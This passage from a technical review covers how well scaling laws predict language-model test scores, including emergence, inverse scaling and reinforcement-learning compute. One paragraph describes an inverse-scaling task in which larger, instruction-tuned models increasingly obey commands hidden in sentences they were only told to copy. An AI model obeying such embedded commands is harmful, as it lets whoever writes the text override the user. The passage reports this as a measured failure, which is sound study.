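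Meta may have succeeded on the test that Bhagia and colleagues predicted worst because of the data it used to fit the sigmoid. It included its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the new small runs and so provided data points further up the curve. Those models had a different tokenizer and different training data, so Meta assumed that the relation between loss and accuracy would carry over. A developer without a previous generation of large models can't use this method.

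Predicting an average over many tests is easier. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models and found that the average error rate over 17 tests falls exponentially as loss falls:

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

The error rate approaches ε when the loss is very high, and k and γ are also fitted constants. The team predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within 1 percentage point, using one twentieth of that model's compute. Predicting loss alone took only one three-hundredth. Predicting error took more compute because the fit improved when the team included a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

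Gadre and colleagues selected the 17 tests from a set of 46, keeping only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. This is sensible for developers who want to compare training recipes using little compute, but it removes the tests on which small models' scores don't help predict how larger models will perform. The researchers also acknowledge that errors on individual tests can be hard to predict.

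### Predicting a score directly from compute

OpenAI did without an intermediate loss in the best-known forecast of a capability. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company describes how it predicted GPT-4's success at writing short Python programs, using models trained with no more than a thousandth of its compute. The problems came from HumanEval, a standard coding test. OpenAI fitted

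−mean(log pass rate) = α·C⁻ᵏ,

where C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed.

Taking logarithms before averaging gives hard problems more weight. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. A forecast of the average logarithm therefore does not directly give the reported HumanEval score, which was 67.0% for GPT-4.

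A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and very low pass rates are hard to measure. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished, using only information available before training began. It published the result for the third-easiest group and called that prediction very accurate. It said the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

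This is a true forecast by the standard of the first section, which makes it stronger evidence than most later work. But OpenAI did not publish the size of the errors, GPT-4's training compute or its number of parameters, so outsiders cannot check how close the forecast was. The method also cannot predict when a model will first solve a problem that every smaller model fails, which is the situation a safety team would often face when studying a new dangerous ability.

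OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training set. It made this prediction shortly after the run began, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It again reports high accuracy but gives no figure.

Krajewski and colleagues later returned to predicting accuracy directly, using their power law for the logarithm of accuracy, which resembles OpenAI's formula. By contrast, Bhagia and colleagues had an average error of over 30 points when they tried to predict accuracy directly from model size and training tokens.

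The difference probably comes from how the models were trained. Krajewski and colleagues kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, so compute alone described each model in the series. Bhagia and colleagues trained their small models on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter, but their target models had roughly 570 and 380, so their direct fit had to extrapolate in this ratio as well as in size. A fixed ratio does not guarantee an accurate prediction, though. Van Adrichem and colleagues also used one, and their standard law was off by 13 points on school mathematics.

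The table compares the published predictions. The third column gives the target model's training compute divided by that of the largest model used in the fit.

| Source | Quantity predicted | Compute multiple | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4's average log pass rate on groups of coding problems | At least 1,000 | No figure |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Accuracy of the 405-billion model on ARC Challenge | 3,800 for the loss, less for the sigmoid | No figure; slightly too low |
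| Bhagia and colleagues | Accuracy of the 13-billion model on eight tests | 200 | 4.2 points on average |
| Gadre and colleagues | Average error of the 6.9-billion model over 17 tests | 24 | Under 1 point |

The two longest extrapolations have no numerical error reported, and the most accurate prediction is for an average. These four results are therefore little evidence of how well anyone could predict the score on an arbitrary test at the scale of a leading model.

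### How many tasks scale smoothly?

Lourie and colleagues reached their figure of 39% by going back to all 46 tests from which Gadre and colleagues had chosen their 17. They asked whether each score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on a validation text, which is text held out from training. Only 18 of the 46 passed. They sorted the tests into six types:

- **Predictable:** the score improves smoothly and fits the line.
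- **Inverse:** the score gets worse as the model improves at predicting text.
- **Nonmonotonic:** the score changes direction, for example rising and then falling.
- **Noisy:** the score improves, but with a great deal of scatter.
- **Trendless:** the score shows no clear relation to the loss.
- **Breakthrough:** the score stays flat and then rises sharply, so the early results reveal little about the later ones.

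The 39% depends on which trends count as predictable and on the sizes of the models studied. Lourie and colleagues count a sigmoid as a breakthrough because it is hard to extrapolate, whereas Bhagia and colleagues build their method on sigmoids and get some accurate predictions from them. Gadre and colleagues' largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and a test that is too hard for every model in a study will seem to have no trend even if larger models improve on it steadily. The figure is best read as the share of tests on which a developer with models of this size could have extrapolated scores with a simple line.

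Lourie and colleagues' other finding, that which training data looks better can depend on the validation text, is harder to explain away. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web text, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader collection. When they plotted HellaSwag scores against loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve. When they instead used loss on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better, scoring higher at the same loss. A likely reason is that a model trained on web text predicts code badly without being any worse at everyday English.

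On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the order of the two groups reversed when the team changed the validation text. The RedPajama models appeared to improve sooner when the team measured loss on C4, but the C4 models appeared to improve sooner when it measured loss on code. Someone using such a curve to decide which data to buy could therefore favor either dataset, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the validation text. Task loss avoids this particular problem because it is measured on the test's own text.

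The set-up of the test can also change the type of curve. Lourie and colleagues compared results from two teams, Gadre and colleagues and Magnusson and colleagues, on ten tests that both had used, and show three where the trends differ. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean scaling law in Magnusson's. The two teams had given the models different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ showed a trend only in Gadre's results, but that was because Magnusson's models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to be visible.

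Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. They note that training neural networks was once notoriously difficult but became routine as methods improved, and they think prediction of test scores could improve in the same way. For now, they advise developers to check that a scaling law holds in their own setup before relying on it.

### Why the wrong answers matter

Some of the irregularity comes from the way multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced this step by step, from the loss on a correct answer to the final mark:

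1. The model gives the correct answer a probability among all the text it could have produced, which fixes the loss on that answer.
2. The tester discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The correct answer's share now depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.
3. The tester marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

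Only the first of these quantities depends on the loss alone. In the researchers' example, a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. The loss on the correct answer is the same however the remaining 0.6 is divided, but the division determines whether the model is right. If each wrong option gets 0.2, the model chooses the correct one, but if a single wrong option gets more than 0.4, the model chooses that option instead.

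A model's loss can therefore improve while its score falls. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.04 and the most probable wrong answer 0.03. A larger model has learned what kind of answer fits the question, so it gives both a higher probability, 0.08 for the correct answer and 0.10 for the wrong one. The loss on the correct answer falls from 3.22 to 2.53 nats, but the larger model is marked wrong because the wrong answer is now more probable.

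Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect using five families of open models and twelve benchmarks. For every question, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Only 40% did when that probability was rescaled so that the listed options summed to one. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The three scoring methods ranked in the same order in over 80% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and statistic they checked.

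Using a smoother measure, the Brier score, did not solve the problem. It gives partial credit according to the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. But it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, so its correlation with compute was no better than that of the rescaled probability. Averaging over questions does not fully solve the problem either, because the effects of probability shifting between wrong options need not cancel out. Such a shift changes whether an answer is marked correct only if one of those options was close to overtaking the correct one.

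This explains why individual questions are erratic, but weak correlations on single questions don't necessarily mean large errors in predicting the score on a whole test. Bhagia and colleagues predicted MMLU scores to within 2 points without modelling the wrong answers. Within one family of models trained on the same data, the average relation between the loss on correct answers and the overall score seems stable enough for such predictions on some tests.

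Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a scaling law to the probability of every wrong option on every question. Encouragingly, they found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude. They did not test whether such laws would extrapolate.

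Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler version, replacing the task loss with one that also takes the wrong answers into account. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the prediction error on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, from 9.4% to 5.4%, but raised it on MMLU from 1.3% to 18.3%. Whether information about wrong answers helps therefore depends on how it is used. This version still summarised a whole test in one number, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the predictions have to be made question by question.

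This problem is specific to multiple-choice tests. The coding forecast for GPT-4 avoided it because a program either passes its checks or doesn't, so there are no wrong options to account for. A different difficulty arises when developers list the options in the prompt and ask for a letter, as they often do. Models do little better than chance at this until they have several billion parameters. Bhagia and colleagues' small models were below that size, so the researchers mostly used a format without letters. Their best results are therefore for a version of these tests that reflects larger models' abilities less accurately.

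### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

More optimistically, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* by Lourie and colleagues. This held even when the models differed in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokenizer. A small model trained for a long time would therefore get the same test scores as a larger one trained briefly, if both had reached the same loss.

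This fits the reversals described above, which appeared between models trained on different data. It is also compatible with the finding about wrong answers. If the data and the loss together determine a model's abilities, they also roughly determine how it treats wrong answers, although the relation may be complicated.

The result lets a developer compare two architectures on the same data without predicting any scores, because the design with the lower loss should also do better on the tests where lower loss helps. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on this assumption when it compares designs by loss alone.

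Even if all models with a loss of 2.0 nats get the same score on a test, that fact alone is not enough to predict the score before a model has reached 2.0. The curve from loss to accuracy could still bend, jump or turn downwards beyond the last model measured. Developers also change their data from one generation of models to the next, and the same loss then no longer corresponds to the same score. Pooling models from many developers, as in observational scaling laws, needs a different approach, which a later section covers.

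### Predicting from the start of a run

Another response is to stop looking for one formula that fits every task. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how a language model's scores will change as training continues. The network learned from 144 training runs, each scored on 66 tasks at many points. Its predictions are based on the scores from the first 20% of a run, the compute used between those scores, and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 tokens of text.

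Over the remaining 80% of each run, the predictor's average error was 1.99 percentage points, 44% lower than the 3.56 points for logistic scaling laws, which fit a sigmoid from average loss to accuracy for each task. On 13 tasks left out of its training, the predictor's error was still lower than that of sigmoids fitted to those tasks.

Each method had information that the other lacked. Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoids the true loss at every point to be predicted, which nobody would know in practice. The neural network saw the early scores of the run it was predicting, and the sigmoids did not. Those scores seem to have mattered a great deal, since a version of the network that received only scores and compute achieved about 90% of the improvement. The probabilities of individual tokens supplied the other 10%, which supports the team's view that averaging the loss throws away useful information,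 though that information accounts for only a small part of the gain.

The sigmoids' error was around four times as large on model families with different data, sizes and architectures as on new runs of familiar families. One would expect this if the relation between loss and accuracy depends on the training data.

The neural network also predicts a range for each score. Ranges meant to contain the true score 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time. The network picked the better of two training runs in 76.6% of cases, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoids, which is useful to a developer deciding which run to continue. However, all the tasks had a fixed set of answers, and Hu and colleagues caution that tasks in which a model writes its own answer may behave differently.

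*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also extrapolates along a training run. For the ARC Challenge accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, a later model in the OLMo series, the typical error was 13 percentage points with an exponential fit to the loss, 7 with a sigmoid fit to the loss, and 2 with a fit to a different proxy for accuracy. This is only one test and one model, but it suggests that ARC Challenge accuracy is hard to predict partly because loss is a poor predictor of it.

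Both methods work only after part of the run is complete. Predicting from the first 20% of a run uses far more compute than Bhagia and colleagues' small models, which need about 1% of the run's compute, and it extrapolates only fivefold. The predictions come too late to inform the decision to start a run, but they can help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing one, or give a safety team notice that a score is about to rise.

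## Why do some abilities appear suddenly or get worse with scale?

Most of the predictions above depend on small models already showing some trace of the ability. On the tasks that Lourie and colleagues call breakthroughs, small models all score at about chance, so there is no trend to extrapolate. On inverse tasks, scores fall as models grow, though they may later rise again. Researchers disagree about whether sudden jumps are real changes in the models or a product of how testers score them.

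### Which abilities did researchers call emergent?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The score stays near chance up to some scale, then rises well above chance. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

They collected their examples from earlier papers. Many involve few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved problems in the prompt before the real question. Others are techniques that help only above a certain scale, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps. The table gives some of the scales they listed.

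| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit from writing out steps in 8-digit addition, after training to do so | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefit from chain-of-thought prompting on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
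| TruthfulQA, a test of answering questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Performance that stays flat as models grow can still improve at larger scales, as it did on the Word in Context benchmark. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it at their largest sizes, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at a larger scale without the major changes they had suggested.

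These scales depend on the training recipe as well as the ability. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, although it was smaller and was trained with less compute. The table is also a historical record, since leading models passed the MMLU threshold long ago. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023.

### Can the scoring create the jump?

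*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that models improve gradually and that strict scoring makes the improvement look sudden. Suppose a problem has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the tester gives credit only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent, the model scores p¹⁰, which stays near zero until p is fairly high and then rises steeply.

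| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 6.5 | 0.003% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The loss per step, −log p, falls by a factor of 4.4 to 5.1 from each row to the next. If that loss follows a power law in model size, the rows correspond to four models, each larger than the last by roughly the same multiple. Their strict scores would be about 0%, 11%, 60% and 90%, which looks like a sudden jump even though the number of wrong steps falls steadily.

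In general, if the loss per token is (c/N)ᵃ for a model with N parameters, the chance of getting k tokens right in a row is

Accuracy = exp(−k·(c/N)ᵃ).

Taking the logarithm turns this back into a power law, the form OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's coding performance. A developer can therefore predict this kind of jump if the small models succeed often enough to measure their success rate. But a model with a true success rate of 0.003% would almost certainly score zero on a test with 1,000 questions.

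Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by asking four versions of GPT-3 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted the errors in each answer instead of requiring an exact match, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the exact match but generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. There is little evidence around the jump itself, because the largest version has 26 times as many parameters as the second largest.

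They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified there appeared under just two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice score that marks each answer right or wrong. That share depends partly on how often testers use those measures, but BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and most of its measures showed no jumps. They also produced new "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing suitable measures. This shows that the choice of measure can create a jump, but not that it explains every jump reported so far.

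Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell while the score was still near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occur on tasks where the model only has to choose an answer, and because the falling loss doesn't show at what scale the score will start to rise.

The strict score may also be the one that matters. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that many practical and policy questions concern all-or-nothing outcomes. For example, a program that needs ten correct steps won't run with only nine. Even if a model progresses smoothly towards getting all ten right, a safety team would still want to know when it will succeed.

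### Are there thresholds in the loss?

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found jumps that remain when performance is measured differently. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested saved versions of each on twelve datasets. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam test called C-Eval, the mathematics test GSM8K and its Chinese translation. The threshold was the same for all three model sizes.

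To test the objection about scoring, Du and colleagues measured the probability that models gave the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval. That probability also began to rise only below the threshold. The Brier score, the squared-error measure from the previous section, improved earlier, but a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and no model above the threshold did better. A model can approach 0.75 by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without learning any right ones. This weakens another of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score.

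The team did not try continuous measures on the mathematics tests, where the argument about multiplying steps applies most directly. Other developers also cannot reuse the value of 2.2, because it depends on the tokenizer and the training text.

A threshold in loss also explains why a jump can appear at a particular model size. Suppose the loss is E + (N₀/N)ᵃ, where N is the number of parameters, and the ability appears once the loss falls below η. The jump then comes at

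N = N₀/(η − E)^(1/a).

We can estimate E, N₀ and a from small models, but if those models all score at chance, we learn only that η is lower than any loss they have reached.

### Do identical training runs give the same abilities?

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that doesn't fully agree with either side. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they can't tell whether a second run would give the same result. The team instead trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training data. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers.

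At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size.

As an invented example, suppose that successful training runs score 95% and failed ones 5%, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises evenly from 14% to 86%. But a developer who trains one model per size might see scores of 5%, 5%, 95%, 95% and 95%, and wrongly conclude that the ability requires at least the third size, when even the smallest size succeeds in 10% of runs.

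The addition task did require a minimum model size, since models with a single layer never learned to handle the longer numbers. But at the smallest sizes where any runs succeeded, most runs still failed. Successful and failed runs still formed two distinct groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

Training a large model dozens of times would be too expensive, so for a more realistic test they took open Qwen2.5 models, reset the final layers to random values and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group that scored near 0% and another that scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The versions with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or higher. The loss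 on MMLU answers also split, but the loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster, so loss on ordinary text can be predictable even when an ability varies unpredictably between runs.

A score near 0% on a four-option test means the model failed to give a valid option, so this split mainly reflects whether the models had learned the answer format. Resetting the last layers also introduces less variation than training from scratch. It is still unclear how much two full training runs of a leading model would differ.

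These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues convincingly explain the jumps in arithmetic, which were among the most prominent examples. Their explanation does not cover MMLU, where both Du and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found sharp changes in continuous measures. On either account, Wei and colleagues are right that a score at chance is little help in predicting when it will rise. Zhao and colleagues add that researchers who train only one model at each size may misjudge the size at which an ability appears.

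### Can developers see an ability before it appears?

Snell and colleagues tried to find the threshold using only models that had not reached it. They relied on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model shows the ability at a higher loss than one that only gets examples in its prompt, and more fine-tuning data moves the threshold further towards weaker models. The team described the score as a flat line followed by a rising one:

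Score = B + A·max(L* − L, 0).

L is the model's loss on ordinary text, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope after the threshold and L* is the loss at which the ability appears. They then fitted L* as a function of n, the number of fine-tuning examples:

L*(n) = C + k·(log n)^α.

Extending this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the predicted threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

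They fitted the curve to saved versions of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the real one on all four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether models can recognize grammatical sentences. They then removed the stronger versions from the fit to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, it could have predicted the ability from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the ability needed. The figure was 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

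An error of 0.1 nats can mean a large difference in model size. The team also applied the method to APPS, a difficult set of programming problems. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. The predicted threshold was about 0.15 nats below that model's loss, and reaching it would take roughly 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never trained a Llama 2 model of that size, so nobody could check the prediction.

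A warning that covers a fourfold increase in compute is also short compared with the thousandfold extrapolation in OpenAI's coding forecast, although OpenAI's smaller models could already solve some of the problems. Fine-tuning needs training examples for a specific ability, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to look for. Snell and colleagues also suspect that the method will work less well for agents, whose tasks combine many skills.

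### Why do larger models do worse on some tasks?

The most probable continuation of a text is not always the right answer. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Each contestant submitted at least 300 examples of a task, along with results on GPT-3 models. The organisers tested the submissions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could tailor a task to the quirks of GPT-3. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes of $5,000 each, and none met the criteria for the larger prizes.

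The organisers proposed four causes. In the first, text that a model has memorised overrides its instructions. For example, Memo Trap asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models are more likely to end it with "fonder" instead.

The second cause is that models imitate human mistakes. In a typical question from the Modus Tollens task, the model is told that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that John has no dog. It must then decide whether it follows that he has no pet. Smaller models were right almost every time and larger ones almost never. However, the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a small model that always answered "Yes" would get full marks without using any logic.

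Misleading examples in the prompt are another cause. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether a bet was worth making, given its odds. In the examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so a model can learn to judge bets by their outcome. The final question describes a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won, so that rule gives the wrong answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that all the examples have correct labels, so checking them for errors would not reveal the problem.

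The remaining cause is an easier task hidden inside the real one. One question in the NeQA dataset is what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models can't handle the format, so they guess and score about 50%. Larger models connect "beagle" with "dog" but miss the "not", so they score below 50%. A model that also handles the negation correctly should score far above 50%, so the full curve would be U-shaped.

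*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) later tested larger models on the eleven prize tasks and found that performance recovered on six. With one worked example in the prompt, the trend on every task became either U-shaped or flat. Performance on NeQA and Modus Tollens recovered only partly, and the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on both.

McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens, but scored below chance on Memo Trap, worse than every GPT-3 model. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 also reversed the trend of larger models doing worse on Hindsight Neglect. These results date from 2023, and the models of 2026 may perform differently.

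Scores can also rise and then fall as models grow. In the task Prompt Injection, a model has to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP, as the models learned to copy the pattern, and then worsened as they began to obey the commands. Some of the worst results came from large models fine-tuned to be helpful or to follow instructions. A developer who measured only the small models would have expected steady improvement in a skill that matters for security.

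Evidence from newer models is harder to interpret. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger models do worse. These make up 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On them, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41% to 54%. The size of the gap partly reflects selection, since these problems were picked out because larger models did worse on them. Still, the result suggests that a rising average can hide falling scores on a minority of questions.

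### When do more capable models make worse forecasts?

The prize tasks are short puzzles, some designed to mislead models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) reported inverse scaling on a more practical problem, forecasting how a series of numbers will continue. The researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down. They gave language models 60 unlabelled numbers from the growth phase and asked for forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. Each forecast consisted of five values, the lowest with a 10% chance that the outcome would fall below it and the highest with a 90% chance.

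On series that grew explosively and then crashed, more capable models tended to forecast worse. Across 27 models, the rank correlation between capability on Epoch AI's index and forecasting performance was −0.62, where +1 would mean that the two rankings were identical and −1 that they were opposite. On series that grew in a straight line before the same kind of sudden drop, the correlation was +0.61 across 30 models. A crash alone was therefore not enough to reverse the ranking; it had to follow explosive growth.

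The error came mainly from the upper end of the forecasts. More capable models detected the exponential trend and extended it further, which raised their high estimates but hardly moved their low ones. When growth stopped, the high estimates were far above the outcome. Extending a linear trend in the same way produces a much smaller error.

The correlation was also negative for COVID-19 cases (−0.54), American house prices before the crash (−0.67) and consumer prices during hyperinflation (−0.59). Merrill and colleagues chose these series because the trend had broken, which penalises forecasts of continued growth even if they were reasonable at the time. Their measles test avoids this problem by covering 1,339 outbreaks in American states and territories between 1928 and 1962, chosen without regard to how severe they became. More capable models were better at forecasting measles two weeks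 ahead (+0.64) but worse at 16 weeks (−0.42). The team found no inverse scaling on influenza, which grows less explosively.

Capable models also differ from weaker ones in their developer, age and training. To separate these factors, the team compared four versions of Llama 3.1. Both larger size and the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant increased the errors after a crash. That training made the error at least ten times as large in 41% of the crash series for the 70-billion-parameter model and in 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model.

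Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. For COVID-19, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39, but for hyperinflation it did not change. When Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, forecast 1980s Brazilian prices, its written reasoning included a possible currency reform, but its median forecasts were still about seven million times too high.

The result depends on the scoring, as in the dispute over emergence. The team also tested the models on a simulated strategy game, where the correlation for forecasts over the longest period was −0.42. When the questions asked only whether a value would pass some threshold, it was +0.45. The penalty on a yes-or-no question is limited, so a forecast that allows for values a million times the threshold is penalized no more than one that allows for values just above it. The coarser measure therefore hides a decline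 here, whereas it exaggerated an improvement in the arithmetic tests. Many forecasting benchmarks use only yes-or-no questions and would miss the failure.

### Can a formula include the bend?

If a curve can stay flat, jump or turn around, a simple power law can't describe it. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a formula that joins several power laws with smooth bends. With one bend, an error y depends on scale x as

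y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·[1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f).

Here a is the irreducible error, b scales the rest of the error, d is where the curve bends, and f controls how gradual the bend is. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1, so the reducible part of the error falls as x^(−c₀). Far above d, it changes as x^(−(c₀+c₁)). If c₁ is negative enough that c₀ + c₁ < 0, the error rises after the bend.

According to the paper, this formula extrapolates considerably better than its rivals on a large set of curves and can describe the sudden improvement in arithmetic. Even with a single bend, it has six adjustable constants, so a close fit to completed results is not surprising. Extrapolation can work only if the small models' results show some trace of the bend.

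That depends on how sharp the bend is. Suppose c₁ = 0.5, f = 0.25, and the largest model in the fit is at one tenth of d. The bend changes the reducible error there by about 0.001%, far less than the noise in any real measurement. At ten times d, the reducible error is only 32% of what the original power law would predict. Two developers could therefore have the same small-model data even if only one of them is about to see a sudden improvement. With a gentler bend, where f = 1, the change at one tenth of d would already be almost 5%, which careful measurements might detect. Fine-tuning can help when the bend is sharp, because it moves the threshold towards models that a developer has already trained.

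## Do the laws hold for reinforcement learning, thinking time and agents?

The laws described so far mostly take as their input the compute used for pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. They use additional compute after training, when they let the model reason at length before answering or work on a task for hours. A pretraining law can't describe the resulting gains, because two copies of the same pretrained model can end up with very different abilities.

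Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) on reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero. That was 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

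### A ceiling for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether the results of reinforcement learning are predictable. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. At each step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 48 problems and received a reward of +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. Every 100 steps, the team measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that it had kept out of training. It fitted the results with a sigmoid:

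R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches but never exceeds. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. M and B describe how efficiently a run approaches the ceiling, but not how high the ceiling is.

For the team's standard run, A was 0.610, B was 1.92 and M was 2,542 GPU-hours. With these constants, the model makes 93% of its possible gain by 10,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 20,000.

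Pretraining also has a limit, the irreducible loss, but models approach it far more slowly. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, whereas in reinforcement learning, well above M, it shrinks the remaining gap to the ceiling by a factor of 83. A developer can therefore keep improving a pretrained model over many orders of magnitude of compute, but soon has to change something about the reinforcement learning to make further progress.

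The ceiling applies only to a given model, dataset and training recipe. The table shows how it moved when the team changed one of these.

| Run | Midpoint M (GPU-hours) | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Longer limit on reasoning | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |

Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so these differences are probably real. The two changes with the latest midpoints look worse than the standard run early on and better later. A developer who compared either change with the standard run after only a little training would choose the wrong one, unless the fitted curves already showed the difference in ceilings.

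### How far ahead did the curve predict?

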